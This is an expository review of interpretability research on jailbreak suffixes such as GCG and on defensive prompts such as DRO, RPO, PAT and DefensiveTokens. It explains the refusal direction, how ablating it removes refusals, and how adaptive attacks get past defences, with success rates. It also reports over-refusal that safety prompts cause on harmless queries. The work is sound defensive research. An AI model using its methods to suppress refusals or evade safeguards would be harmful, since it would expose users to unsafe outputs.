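# What learned defensive and adversarial prompt tokens do inside a language model

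## Optimized prompts and how researchers look inside a model

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained to follow instructions, hold a conversation, and refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Whether it refuses depends on all the text it receives, so a short addition can cause or prevent a refusal. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually unreadable, that an attacker adds to the end of a request and optimizes to make the model comply when it would otherwise refuse. A defensive prefix is text, or a set of learned vectors, that a developer places before the input to make the model safer. The prefix does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

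These additions matter in two settings. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to comply with a request it was supposed to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but something the model reads on their behalf, such as a web page or an email, contains an instruction meant to override theirs. The model should refuse a jailbreak, but when it encounters an injection it should carry on with the user's task and treat the planted instruction as ordinary text.

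An optimization procedure that finds the added tokens scores them only by the output they produce, so the scores don't show why the tokens work. To learn why, researchers have to measure and alter the model's internal activity, which requires some knowledge of how the network processes a prompt.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers that serves as the token's starting vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

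x (after the layer) = x (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. At any depth, the vector at a position equals its original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

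The residual stream is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so a researcher can measure how far one component moved the total in some direction, and can subtract that contribution to see what changes. Most of the methods below rely on this.

Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each token, it computes weights, adding up to one, over that token and the earlier ones, then adds in a mixture of information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Information moves only forward, because a mask blocks every position from attending to later ones.

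Because of the mask, a prompt can affect activations only at its own positions and at later ones. A prefix can therefore change the activations on the tokens of a harmful request, while a suffix, which comes after the request, leaves them unchanged. A suffix can still affect the reply and the chat template tokens before it, which are fixed tokens that mark turns in a conversation. Much of the research on refusal takes its measurements at the few template tokens just before the reply.

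### Strings, soft prompts and what the search rewards

An optimized prompt can be a discrete string or a soft prompt. A string consists of tokens from the vocabulary, so anyone can paste it into a chat window, but it is awkward to optimize because tokens can't be changed gradually. A soft prompt is a sequence of trainable embedding vectors that need not match any word. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust it smoothly, but using it requires feeding vectors directly into the model, which normally only the developer can do. Attacks therefore tend to be strings and learned defences are often vectors, though there are exceptions on both sides.

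*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard suffix attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG searches for suffix tokens that make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request, on the theory that a reply that begins with agreement will usually go on to comply. Some of the suffixes worked on many different requests, and even on models not used in the search.

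Soft prompts come from a more benign line of work. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, wanted a cheap way to adapt one large model to many tasks. They froze the model, placed a few trainable vectors P in front of the embedded input X, and trained those vectors to make the correct output Y likely:

L(P) = −log p(Y | [P; X])

[P; X] means the two sequences joined end to end. Training backpropagates the gradient through the whole network but updates only P. For the largest model tested, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers. On that model, prompt tuning matched full retraining on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, but it lagged behind on smaller models.

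Since the weights never change, a soft prompt can only use computations the network can already perform. But a defensive soft prompt doesn't necessarily work by triggering a familiar behaviour such as refusal. Vectors that match no word may put the model in states that no ordinary text would produce, and its behaviour in those states need not resemble its behaviour elsewhere.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, used prompt tuning as a defence. They trained five vectors for each of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same form of loss. Half of the training examples were ordinary, and the other half had an instruction injected into the data. The target responses came from the undefended model, which preserved its usual style. The loss is therefore low when the model answers the user's question despite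 the injection, and would usually be high if it refused. A more recent system, in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), uses much the same method with 20 vectors on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. It computes the loss only on the reply, not on the prompt.

GCG also minimizes a loss of this form. It adjusts discrete tokens after the request, with an agreeable opening as the target, while the defence adjusts vectors before the request, with a normal answer as the target. Neither loss contains a term for the model's internal computation, so two prefixes could reach the same loss through quite different computations, and the training curve would not show the difference.

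### The refusal direction

The most useful landmark for comparing those routes comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after each request. For a given layer and token position, let μ be the mean activation over the harmful requests and ν the mean over the harmless ones. The difference is a vector:

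r = μ − ν

This gives one candidate for every combination of layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on a separate validation set. They kept the one that best suppressed refusal when they removed it and induced refusal when they added it, while disturbing other behaviour as little as possible. This candidate is the refusal direction. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, which has the same direction.

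Adding the direction means adding r to the activations at the layer it came from, at every token position:

x′ = x + r

Removing it, which the literature calls directional ablation, means subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along r̂:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x is a single number, the activation's component along the direction. Arditi and colleagues applied this second operation at every layer and every position so that no later layer could add the direction back.

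In a two-dimensional example, suppose the direction is the unit vector r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is x = (5, 10). The activation's component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Ablation subtracts 11 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.6, 8.8) and leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose component along r̂ is 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. Adding r = (3, 4) to the original activation instead gives (8, 14) and raises the component from 11 to 16. A real residual stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, and ablating one direction leaves the components along all perpendicular directions unchanged.

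Arditi and colleagues applied both operations to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

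After ablation, most models scored about the same as the originals on tests of knowledge, reasoning and grade-school mathematics, which suggests that ablation doesn't reduce refusals simply by damaging the model as a whole. The consistent exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where accuracy dropped. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are similar to topics a model might refuse to discuss.

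The "refusal direction" is named for its effect when researchers intervene on it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning is unclear, and it could stand for "harm" or "danger". This is hard to settle because they built the vector from harmful and harmless requests that differed both in content and in how the model responded. Finding one direction that works also doesn't rule out others. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses refusal as its example of a concept that a model may encode in several places at once.

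### Correlation and cause

Computing r̂ · x for a prompt measures the activation's component along the refusal direction, which may correlate with refusal without causing it. Researchers can test for a causal effect by changing the component and observing the reply. The other common tools also either measure something inside the model or change it and observe the effect.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, for instance to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compares it with a threshold. High accuracy means that the information is present in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats this disconnect as a main limitation of the method. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a probe can succeed even on activations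 with no causal link to the output, so researchers should use probes to suggest hypotheses. They can test such a hypothesis by removing the probe's direction with the ablation formula above and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

Sparse autoencoders start without labels. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them:

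x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients z, and the penalty on size pushes most coefficients to zero. Researchers then name each direction, or feature, by reading the texts on which its coefficient is largest. These names rest on correlation, so a "refusal" feature that becomes active whenever a defensive prefix is present may cause the defence or only accompany it.

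Turning a feature up or down and checking the output gives causal evidence, but the intervention can also disturb other features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes such steering as "controlled damage" to the model. In the paper's experiments, features selected without checking their causal effect steered the model nearly as well as those selected with that check. Correlational labels can therefore be good guides to what a feature does, but this may not hold in a new case.

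Activation patching tests causation directly, by changing activations inside the model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the model completes a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run, the sentence mentions the Colosseum instead. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored version. If the answer moves towards Paris, that component carried information that matters to the answer. For a defensive prefix, a natural version of the experiment is to copy activations from a defended run into an undefended one and see which of them reproduce the defence.

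The result depends on the comparison. In one factual-recall experiment by Zhang and Nanda, adding random noise to the prompt's embeddings produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping in another name did. They prefer the swap because noise can put the model in states it would not normally reach. A soft prompt may raise a similar problem, so a fair test needs a control, such as the same number of untrained vectors.

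Attention knockout tests whether a model relies on a direct route between two positions. Geva and colleagues block one position from attending to another by setting the corresponding entry of the attention mask to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. They had GPT-2 and GPT-J complete statements such as one naming the owner of Beats Music. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject's tokens across a band of middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Knockout gives causal evidence about the direct route only. Information can also reach the last position through an intermediate token, so a small effect does not prove that the source was irrelevant. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) applies both knockout and patching to GCG suffixes.

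Ablation can also miss a component's role, because a backup elsewhere in the network may take over when the component is removed. Barez and colleagues therefore separate two causal claims, that a component is necessary (removing it degrades the behaviour) and that it is sufficient (activating it alone reproduces the behaviour). Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction for both, but few claims about defensive tokens have been tested this way.

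### Three accounts of defensive tokens

Researchers can use these tools to describe what each of three candidate explanations of a defensive prefix would look like inside the model.

On one account, the prefix strengthens a tendency to refuse that the model already learned in safety training. The main evidence is from *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024), where safety prompts typically moved queries, including harmless ones, in a "higher-refusal" direction. If this account is right, a defended prompt should have a larger component along the refusal direction at the template tokens than the same prompt without the prefix, and ablating that direction should undo most of the protection. Some harmless requests should also move towards refusal, unless the training specifically prevented it.

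On the reduced-influence account, the prefix makes the injected text affect the reply less. This fits the aim of Chen and colleagues, whose vectors are meant to make the model ignore an injection and finish the user's task. The account predicts little movement along the refusal direction. Instead, the positions that produce the reply should receive less information from the injected text, either because they attend to it less or because the prefix has changed the information its tokens carry. Activations in a defended run with an attack should resemble those in a run without an attack. Ablating the refusal direction should make little difference, but blocking attention to the injected text in the undefended model should have a similar effect to the defence.

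On the surface-cue account, a defence learns to react to features that the training attacks share instead of to the attack itself. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that the attacks in many training sets look alike: they come late in the prompt, contain particular strings or stick to a few topics. A defence can therefore score well by reacting to those features alone. The defended models in that work are fine-tuned, so it remains to be shown that a learned prefix takes the same shortcut. It could, since the injections used to train DefensiveTokens came in only two variants. If this account is right, harmless text with the telltale position or wording should set off the defence's internal change, and a real attack without them should not. An attacker could then evade the defence fairly easily by avoiding those cues.

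The accounts can overlap. A surface cue might trigger the refusal direction or reduce the model's attention to certain text. The mechanism may also depend on what the tokens were trained for, because training rewards refusals for a prefix against jailbreaks and ordinary answers for a prefix against injections.

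## The view that defensive prompts strengthen an existing tendency to refuse

Safety training leaves most chat models with some tendency to refuse, and the simplest account of a defensive prompt is that it strengthens this tendency. The best evidence comes from ordinary written safety prompts, which developers often place at the start of a conversation to tell the model to be helpful but avoid harmful content. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues examined how these prompts change a model's activations, then trained soft prompts to make the same change more selectively.

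### Better recognition or greater readiness

Zheng and colleagues started with two hypotheses. The first was that a safety prompt helps the model recognize harmful requests, which should move the activations for harmful and harmless requests further apart. The second was that the model already recognizes harm well enough, and the prompt only makes it more likely to refuse. In that case, the activations for both kinds of request should move towards refusal, and the gap between them need not grow.

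They tested this on eight open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama-2, using three safety prompts. They matched each of 100 harmful queries with a harmless one so that differences in form would not be mistaken for differences in harmfulness. For each query, they recorded the last-layer residual stream at the final input token. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and looked at where the queries fell along the leading directions.

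Harmful and harmless queries were already well separated without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't separate them further. The prompt typically moved both groups in the same direction, towards the region where the models refused more often, which favours the readiness hypothesis. This shift also explains a familiar side effect of safety prompts: they make models more likely to refuse harmless queries too.

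How much over-refusal a shift like this causes depends on how likely the model already was to refuse the query. Suppose the model gives each query a refusal score s and refuses with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and a safety prompt adds 1.5 to every score. A disguised harmful request with a score of −0.5 goes from a 38% chance of refusal to 73%. A harmless question with an alarming word in it, starting at −1, goes from 27% to 62%. A question about pasta, starting at −6, goes from 0.2% to 1.1%, so a benchmark full of such questions would show almost no over-refusal. The prompt improves safety without changing the distances between the scores.

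Measurements of outputs show roughly this pattern. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a defended model to classify whether it would comply with or refuse a query, and recorded the probability of refusal. They measured how far each defence shifted the average probability for harmful and for harmless queries, and whether the gap between the two distributions widened. Written safety reminders raised the probability of refusal for both kinds of query without necessarily widening the gap. Rewriting the query, for example by first having the model analyse the user's intention, tended to widen it. Their main experiments used LLaVA-1.5, which takes images as well as text. They measured no activations, so their results independently support only the behavioural half of the claim.

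The side effect was also larger where harmless queries looked harmful. On MOSSBench, a test set with many such queries, a reminder to be responsible raised the share of harmful queries that the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA blocked from 30% to 47%, but lowered the share of harmless queries it answered from 96% to 92%. On MM-SafetyBench, where harmful and harmless queries are easier to tell apart, the same reminder lowered the share of harmless queries answered by one percentage point. With both the reminder and safety fine-tuning, the model blocked 74% of harmful queries on MOSSBench and answered 62% of harmless ones, so the effects of the two methods added up on both kinds of query. Another reminder that Long and colleagues tried did not reduce the share of harmless queries answered, but it raised the share of harmful queries blocked by only 4 points.

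### Directed Representation Optimization

If a written prompt moves every query towards refusal, a better prompt would move harmful queries towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Zheng and colleagues trained soft prompts to do this with a method they called Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), which starts with the embeddings of a written safety prompt and adjusts them.

Before training the prompt, they built a simplified map of the model's activations. Let x be the last-layer vector at the final input token, which in Llama-2 7B has 4,096 entries. They projected it onto a few principal components:

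g(x) = Vᵀ(x − a)

Here a is the average activation and the columns of V are the chosen components, so g(x) has only a handful of entries. In this small space they fitted a logistic regression to how often the model refused each query:

f(x) = w · g(x) + b

The fitted probability of refusal is σ(f(x)). DRO's refusal direction is w, along which this probability rises fastest. A second regression of the same form, h(x), predicts whether the query is harmful.

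Training then compares two activations for each query, x₀ with the original written prompt and x₁ with the adjusted one. Write Δ for the change in the refusal score, f(x₁) − f(x₀). The loss has three terms:

- The refusal term is −log σ(Δ) for a harmful query and −log(1 − σ(Δ)) for a harmless one. It rewards a higher refusal score on harmful queries and a lower one on harmless queries, so it guards against compliance and over-refusal together.
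- The harmfulness term has the same form but uses the change in h. It keeps the adjusted prompt from blurring the distinction between harmful and harmless queries that the model already draws.
- The regularization term penalizes the squared length of the part of x₁ − x₀ that lies outside the few chosen components. It protects everything else the activation encodes, and with it the model's general abilities.

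The refusal term penalizes the uniform shift that written prompts produce. When Δ = 0, each query contributes log 2, or about 0.69, so a matched pair of one harmful and one harmless query contributes 1.39. If the prompt raises both scores by 2, the harmful query contributes 0.13 and the harmless one 2.13, which increases the total to 2.25. If it instead raises the harmful query's score by 2 and lowers the harmless one's by 2, the total drops to 0.25.

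On AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues released with the GCG attack, the models complied with an average of 10.3% of requests under the written prompt. Ordinary prompt tuning, which starts from the same text but trains on the wording of replies, reduced this to 6.8%, and DRO reduced it to 1.4%. When Zheng and colleagues trained DRO without the refusal term, compliance was 10.0%, almost the same as under the written prompt.

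This ablation is also evidence about the two hypotheses. Without the refusal term, training still pushed the harmfulness scores of the two groups apart, but the models complied about as often as before. A clearer harmfulness signal, at least as measured at the last layer, therefore had little effect on compliance by itself, while a push along the refusal direction had a large effect. However, the regression for h is only a probe, so the model may not use the direction it finds.

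Zheng and colleagues also tested the prompts against transferred GCG suffixes, which an attacker had optimized without access to the defended model. With ordinary prompt tuning, Llama-2's compliance rose from 2% to 27%. The AdvBench scores had not revealed this weakness, since both kinds of trained prompt improved on the written text when the requests came without an attack. Ordinary prompt tuning may be more vulnerable because it has no equivalent of DRO's regularization term, so it can move activations anywhere that fits the training replies, perhaps to places where refusal is easy to disrupt. DRO seems to hold up reasonably well. In a later comparison by Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, GCG succeeded on 3% of attempts against Llama-2 with DRO and 36% with no defence.

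### Does the finding extend to other learned prefixes?

DRO shows that a soft prompt can reduce harmful compliance by moving activations along a refusal direction. It doesn't show that learned prefixes usually work this way, because its loss directly rewards that movement. Ordinary prompt tuning is more informative because its loss doesn't include activations. Under GCG attack, a prefix tuned this way made Llama-2 thirteen times as likely to comply, which is hard to explain if the prefix simply strengthened the model's refusals.

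The analysis of written prompts isn't circular in this way, but it is limited by its use of the last layer, whose vector is used directly to predict the next token. Any prompt that makes a reply more likely to open with an apology must change that vector accordingly, whether it strengthens a general refusal response, alters how the model interprets the request, or makes one stock phrase more likely. Movement towards refusal in this layer therefore shows little more than that the model refuses more often. The finding that harmful and harmless queries didn't separate further is more informative, but the prompts could still have changed the vectors in earlier layers, where the model may assess the request before it determines its reply.

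DRO's refusal direction also isn't the one that Arditi and colleagues found. Theirs is a difference in means, chosen for its effect on refusal, whereas w is a regression weight, fitted to refusal rates inside a small subspace of the last layer. The two procedures can give different answers even on the same data. If two groups have means μ and ν and are both normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the direction that best classifies them is proportional to

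Σ⁻¹(μ − ν)

and not to μ − ν. Suppose the means differ by 2 along each of two axes, and the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The difference in means is (2, 2). The classifier's direction is (2, 0.5), because it discounts the noisier axis, and the angle between the two is about 31 degrees. So a prompt that moves activations along w may move them less, or hardly at all, along the direction that Arditi and colleagues showed to control refusal.

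With DefensiveTokens there is little reason to expect movement along either one, since their training rewards normal answers instead of refusals.

### Optimized strings

In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) explicitly state the strengthening view for a different kind of defence. Their method, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), produces a 20-token string that the developer's system adds after the user's input. During training, the procedure periodically picks the jailbreak from a small set that works best against the current string, then swaps tokens in the string to make a refusal more likely. Zhou and colleagues trained the string on Llama-2 7B with 25 harmful instructions and three kinds of jailbreak.

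Zhou and colleagues found that the finished RPO string caused no unnecessary refusals on harmless prompts, even though none of the training examples were harmless. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, barely changed, and scores on MT-Bench, which grades conversations, fell a little. They infer from these results that RPO "only strengthens this inclination rather than introducing a new refusal mechanism", the inclination being the model's existing tendency to reject harmful instructions. They add that an RPO string takes about an eighth as much computation to optimize as a GCG suffix, which they attribute to models already being inclined to refuse. They also cite the string's transfer to other models as evidence. The string trained on Llama-2 reduced the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, from 50% to 6% on GPT-4.

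These are all observations about outputs, and they fit other explanations too. GCG's attack suffixes also transfer between models, so transfer alone is not evidence that a prompt strengthens refusal. The little effort needed to produce refusals suggests that refusal is an easy output to reach on a harmful request, but it doesn't show how the prompts produce it.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) also gives evidence against the claim about harmless prompts. It tested RPO on three diffusion language models, which begin with a masked reply and fill in many positions in parallel instead of writing from left to right. On LLaDA-8B, RPO reduced average attack success from 63% to 43%. Refusals stayed below 1% on ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, but rose from 12% to 28% on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble unsafe ones. A second version of LLaDA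 gave similar figures, and on Dream-7B, XSTest refusals rose from 28% to 58%.

This looks much like the uniform shift in the pasta example. It would explain why Zhou and colleagues saw no over-refusal on general benchmarks while Hazimeh and colleagues saw a lot of it on XSTest. In that sense, the contrary result supports the strengthening view, though it weakens one of the arguments for it. The comparison is imperfect because diffusion models let every position attend to every other. In a standard model, an RPO string comes after the request, so it can't change the activations on the request's own tokens.

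Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), the defence that Mo and colleagues propose, places its tokens before the request and does include harmless examples. Its prefix has 15 tokens. Training alternates between improving an adversarial suffix and improving the prefix, and the prefix minimizes a weighted sum:

α · L(answer to a harmless question) + (1 − α) · L(refusal of an attacked harmful request)

Each L is the negative log-probability of a target reply. Mo and colleagues varied α and confirmed that lowering it gives more protection but worse general performance. The harmless questions came from real Bing searches, so few of them are likely to resemble harmful requests. The same is likely true of the questions in MMLU and MT-Bench, which Mo and colleagues used to check for side effects. A good result on those tests therefore doesn't show how PAT treats harmless questions that do resemble harmful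 requests, which a uniform shift toward refusal would affect most.

PAT's side effects suggest that the prefix changes more than refusal. Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 6.55 to 6.68. Mo and colleagues traced this to higher marks in areas such as coding and reasoning, which outweighed lower marks in areas that depend on recalling knowledge. A prefix that only made the model more likely to refuse probably wouldn't improve its code. The differences are small, though, and almost any extra text at the start of a prompt could cause them.

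Attackers who know about PAT can still get past it fairly often. When Mo and colleagues let attackers optimize with the defence in place, GCG succeeded on 23% of attempts against Vicuna and 12% against Llama-2, compared with 1% and 0% when the attackers didn't know about the prefix. RPO did better in a similar test by Zhou and colleagues, where adaptive GCG succeeded on 1% of attempts against Vicuna-13B and adaptive PAIR on 20%. A fixed push towards refusal would produce results like these, since an attacker could overcome it by optimizing harder, but so would most other mechanisms.

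### Dependence on earlier safety training

If a defensive prompt strengthens a tendency that safety training created, it should do little for a model with weak safety training. Results for written prompts support this prediction. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added the same written reminder to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and ran 13 attacks on each in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of jailbreak attacks and defences. Averaged over the 13 attacks, the reminder stopped about 91% of previously successful attempts on Llama and 31% on Mistral. Against PAP, which uses persuasion, the figures were 94% and 1%.

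Xu and colleagues suggest that the reminder worked less well on Mistral because Mistral had weaker safety training. They list several stages of safety training for Llama, but only a system prompt for Mistral. The models also differ in other ways, but another defence in the same comparison provides evidence against Mistral simply being harder to defend. Circuit breakers, which change the model's weights, stopped about 77% of the attacks on Llama and 71% on Mistral. The large gap was specific to the reminder, which has to rely on what the model has already learned.

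Zhou and colleagues explain a failure of RPO in the same way. Against a set of hand-written jailbreaks, RPO reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna-13B from 79% to only 70%, while rephrasing the request reduced it to 15%. They suspect that Vicuna, an older model, had too little safety training for the string to build on.

Mo and colleagues' results for 7-billion-parameter models complicate this view. The table gives average success rates over five attacks and the share of successful attacks that each defence removed.

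| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Reduction | Llama-2-7B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | | 32.6% | |
| Written reminder | 70.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 96% |
| DRO | 10.0% | 86% | 1.0% | 97% |
| PAT | 1.8% | 97% | 0.8% | 98% |

The written reminder's effect depends on the model even more than in the comparison by Xu and colleagues. Vicuna's results with and without it match to the percentage point on all five attacks, which is suspiciously exact. The gap between the models is much smaller with DRO and almost disappears with PAT. The scoring explains at most part of this narrowing. For three of the attacks, Mo and colleagues counted any reply containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a failed attack, and PAT trains the model to produce such phrases. But GPT-4 judged the replies to the other two attacks, and PAT still kept their success rates on Vicuna to 1% and 2%.

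PAT's success on Vicuna has at least two possible explanations. Vicuna was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, some of which contain refusals, so it presumably has a weak tendency to refuse that an optimized prefix can exploit much better than an English sentence can. This explanation is consistent with the strengthening view. Alternatively, the search may have found tokens that make an apology likely through a mechanism that depends little on safety training, while the harmless examples trained the prefix not to interfere with ordinary requests. Attack success rates would look the same in both cases. Ablating the refusal direction with PAT's prefix in place would help distinguish them. The closest experiments so far use written system prompts, in models from which researchers had already removed that direction.

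## The view that adversarial suffixes weaken the refusal signal

If a safety prompt works by moving activations towards refusal, an adversarial suffix may work by moving them away. On this view, the model still processes the harmful request, but the activity that normally leads to a refusal stays too weak to produce one. A defence that strengthens refusal would then shift activations along the same direction as the attack but the opposite way, and the outcome would depend on which shift was larger. There is good evidence that suffixes weaken the refusal signal, but it is much less clear that this is all they do.

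### One suffix in one small model

Arditi and colleagues tested this view on Qwen 1.8B, the smallest of their 13 models. They used GCG to produce 100 suffixes of 20 tokens, each optimized for one harmful request, and chose one that also worked on a wide range of others. They then ran 128 harmful requests that the model normally refuses in three versions: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a fresh random suffix of the same length. At each layer, they recorded the residual stream x at the last token before the reply and computed its cosine similarity with the refusal direction:

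cos(x, r) = (r̂ · x) / |x|

The similarity was high for the bare requests and stayed high with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for 128 harmless requests. Adding any 20 tokens lengthens the prompt and puts more text between the request and the reply, and the random suffixes control for this. The fall therefore depends on which tokens the suffix contains.

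Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that studying one suffix in one model doesn't fully explain the mechanism. They wanted to study more, but had trouble finding suffixes that worked across many prompts and models. An unusually versatile suffix may also not be typical of the other 99 suffixes.

The experiment is also correlational, since it didn't test whether restoring the lost component would bring the refusals back. Interventions on the direction itself make a causal role plausible, though a suffix changes other things as well. Subtracting r at a single layer of Llama-3 8B reduced the share of replies containing a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%.

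Cosine similarity can also fall when the component along the refusal direction stays the same, because the formula divides by the activation's length. Suppose r̂ = (1, 0) and x = (6, 8). The component along r̂ is 6, the length is 10 and the similarity is 0.6. If a suffix adds 9.5 along the second axis, the activation becomes (6, 17.5), with a length of 18.5. The similarity drops to 0.32, but the component is still 6. This could matter in practice because these models rescale the vector before each attention or MLP block. A suffix might therefore weaken refusal either by reducing the component along r̂ or by adding so much in other directions that rescaling shrinks it.

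### What makes a suffix transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) provide much broader evidence in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, where they investigated why a suffix optimized for one request often works on others. For each of four models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, they generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. Pairing every suffix with the 99 other requests gives 990,000 pairs per model. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000 replies.

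They measured three quantities at the end of the instruction. Let v be the refusal direction, a the activation for the bare request, and a′ the activation with the suffix:

- Refusal connectivity is a · v, which measures how strongly the bare request activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is a · v − a′ · v, which measures how far the suffix moves the activation against that direction.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to v.

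If v = (1, 0) and a suffix moves the activation from (6, 8) to (2, 11), the connectivity is 6, the push is 6 − 2 = 4 and the orthogonal shift is 11 − 8 = 3. The push is a difference of dot products, so dilution alone can't produce it.

Ball and colleagues then used logistic regression to predict which attacks would succeed, accounting for differences in how easy requests are to jailbreak and how potent suffixes are. The table gives each predictor's coefficient in a regression on that predictor alone, then in a regression with all three predictors and their interactions. An asterisk marks values that are not statistically significant.

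| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.31* / −1.29 | 2.59 / 3.05 | 1.44 / 0.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | −1.54 / −4.85 | 2.87 / 3.45 | 0.08 / −0.78 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.08* / −1.38 | 3.56 / 3.61 | 2.54 / −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.07* / −0.18* | 1.28 / 1.06 | 1.06 / 0.53 |

A coefficient of β means that raising the predictor by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^β. In the joint regression, this factor for suffix push is about 3 in Llama-3.2 and 37 in Llama-2. Success can still be rare when the factor is large. For a typical pair in Llama-3.2, one standard deviation of extra push raises the fitted probability of success from 0.14% to 0.41%.

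Suffix push was the most consistent predictor, as expected under the suppression view. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one was a much weaker predictor. Together, the three quantities accounted for 50% to 69% of the variation in three of the models, but only 19% in Llama-3.2, where transfer was rarest.

Refusal connectivity is harder to interpret because in Qwen and Llama-2 it matters only in the joint regression. One possible reason is that a suffix can lower a stronger refusal signal further. Suppose two requests start with refusal components of 10 and 14, and the model complies below 5. A suffix that lowers both to 4 succeeds on both, with pushes of 6 and 10, so the starting level alone does not predict success. But if both requests receive a push of 6, they end at 4 and 8, and only the first attack succeeds. For a given push, a stronger starting signal protects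 the model.

The pattern partly holds across models. For suffixes optimized on Llama-3.2 and tried on Qwen, push and connectivity had the same signs as within Qwen. Suffixes optimized on Qwen had very few successes on Llama-3.2, and no predictor was significant.

Ball and colleagues also ran two kinds of intervention. They first had Vicuna rephrase each request in ten ways. Versions with a stronger refusal signal were only slightly harder to attack, and the correlation between the change in signal and the change in success was −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama-3.2. They then added a reward for suffix push to GCG's loss on Llama-3.2. Success across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below the original rate when the reward was too large. The push therefore seems to contribute to success, but maximizing it isn't a good substitute for GCG's original objective.

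### Movement outside the refusal direction

If adversarial suffixes work only by suppressing the refusal signal, then only movement along the refusal direction should matter, and orthogonal shift should not predict success once a regression includes suffix push. Ball and colleagues found that orthogonal shift on its own predicted success in all four models, but this could be a by-product of the push, since a suffix that moves the activation a long way will usually move it in many directions. In Qwen, including the push reduces the coefficient for orthogonal shift from 1.44 to 0.29.

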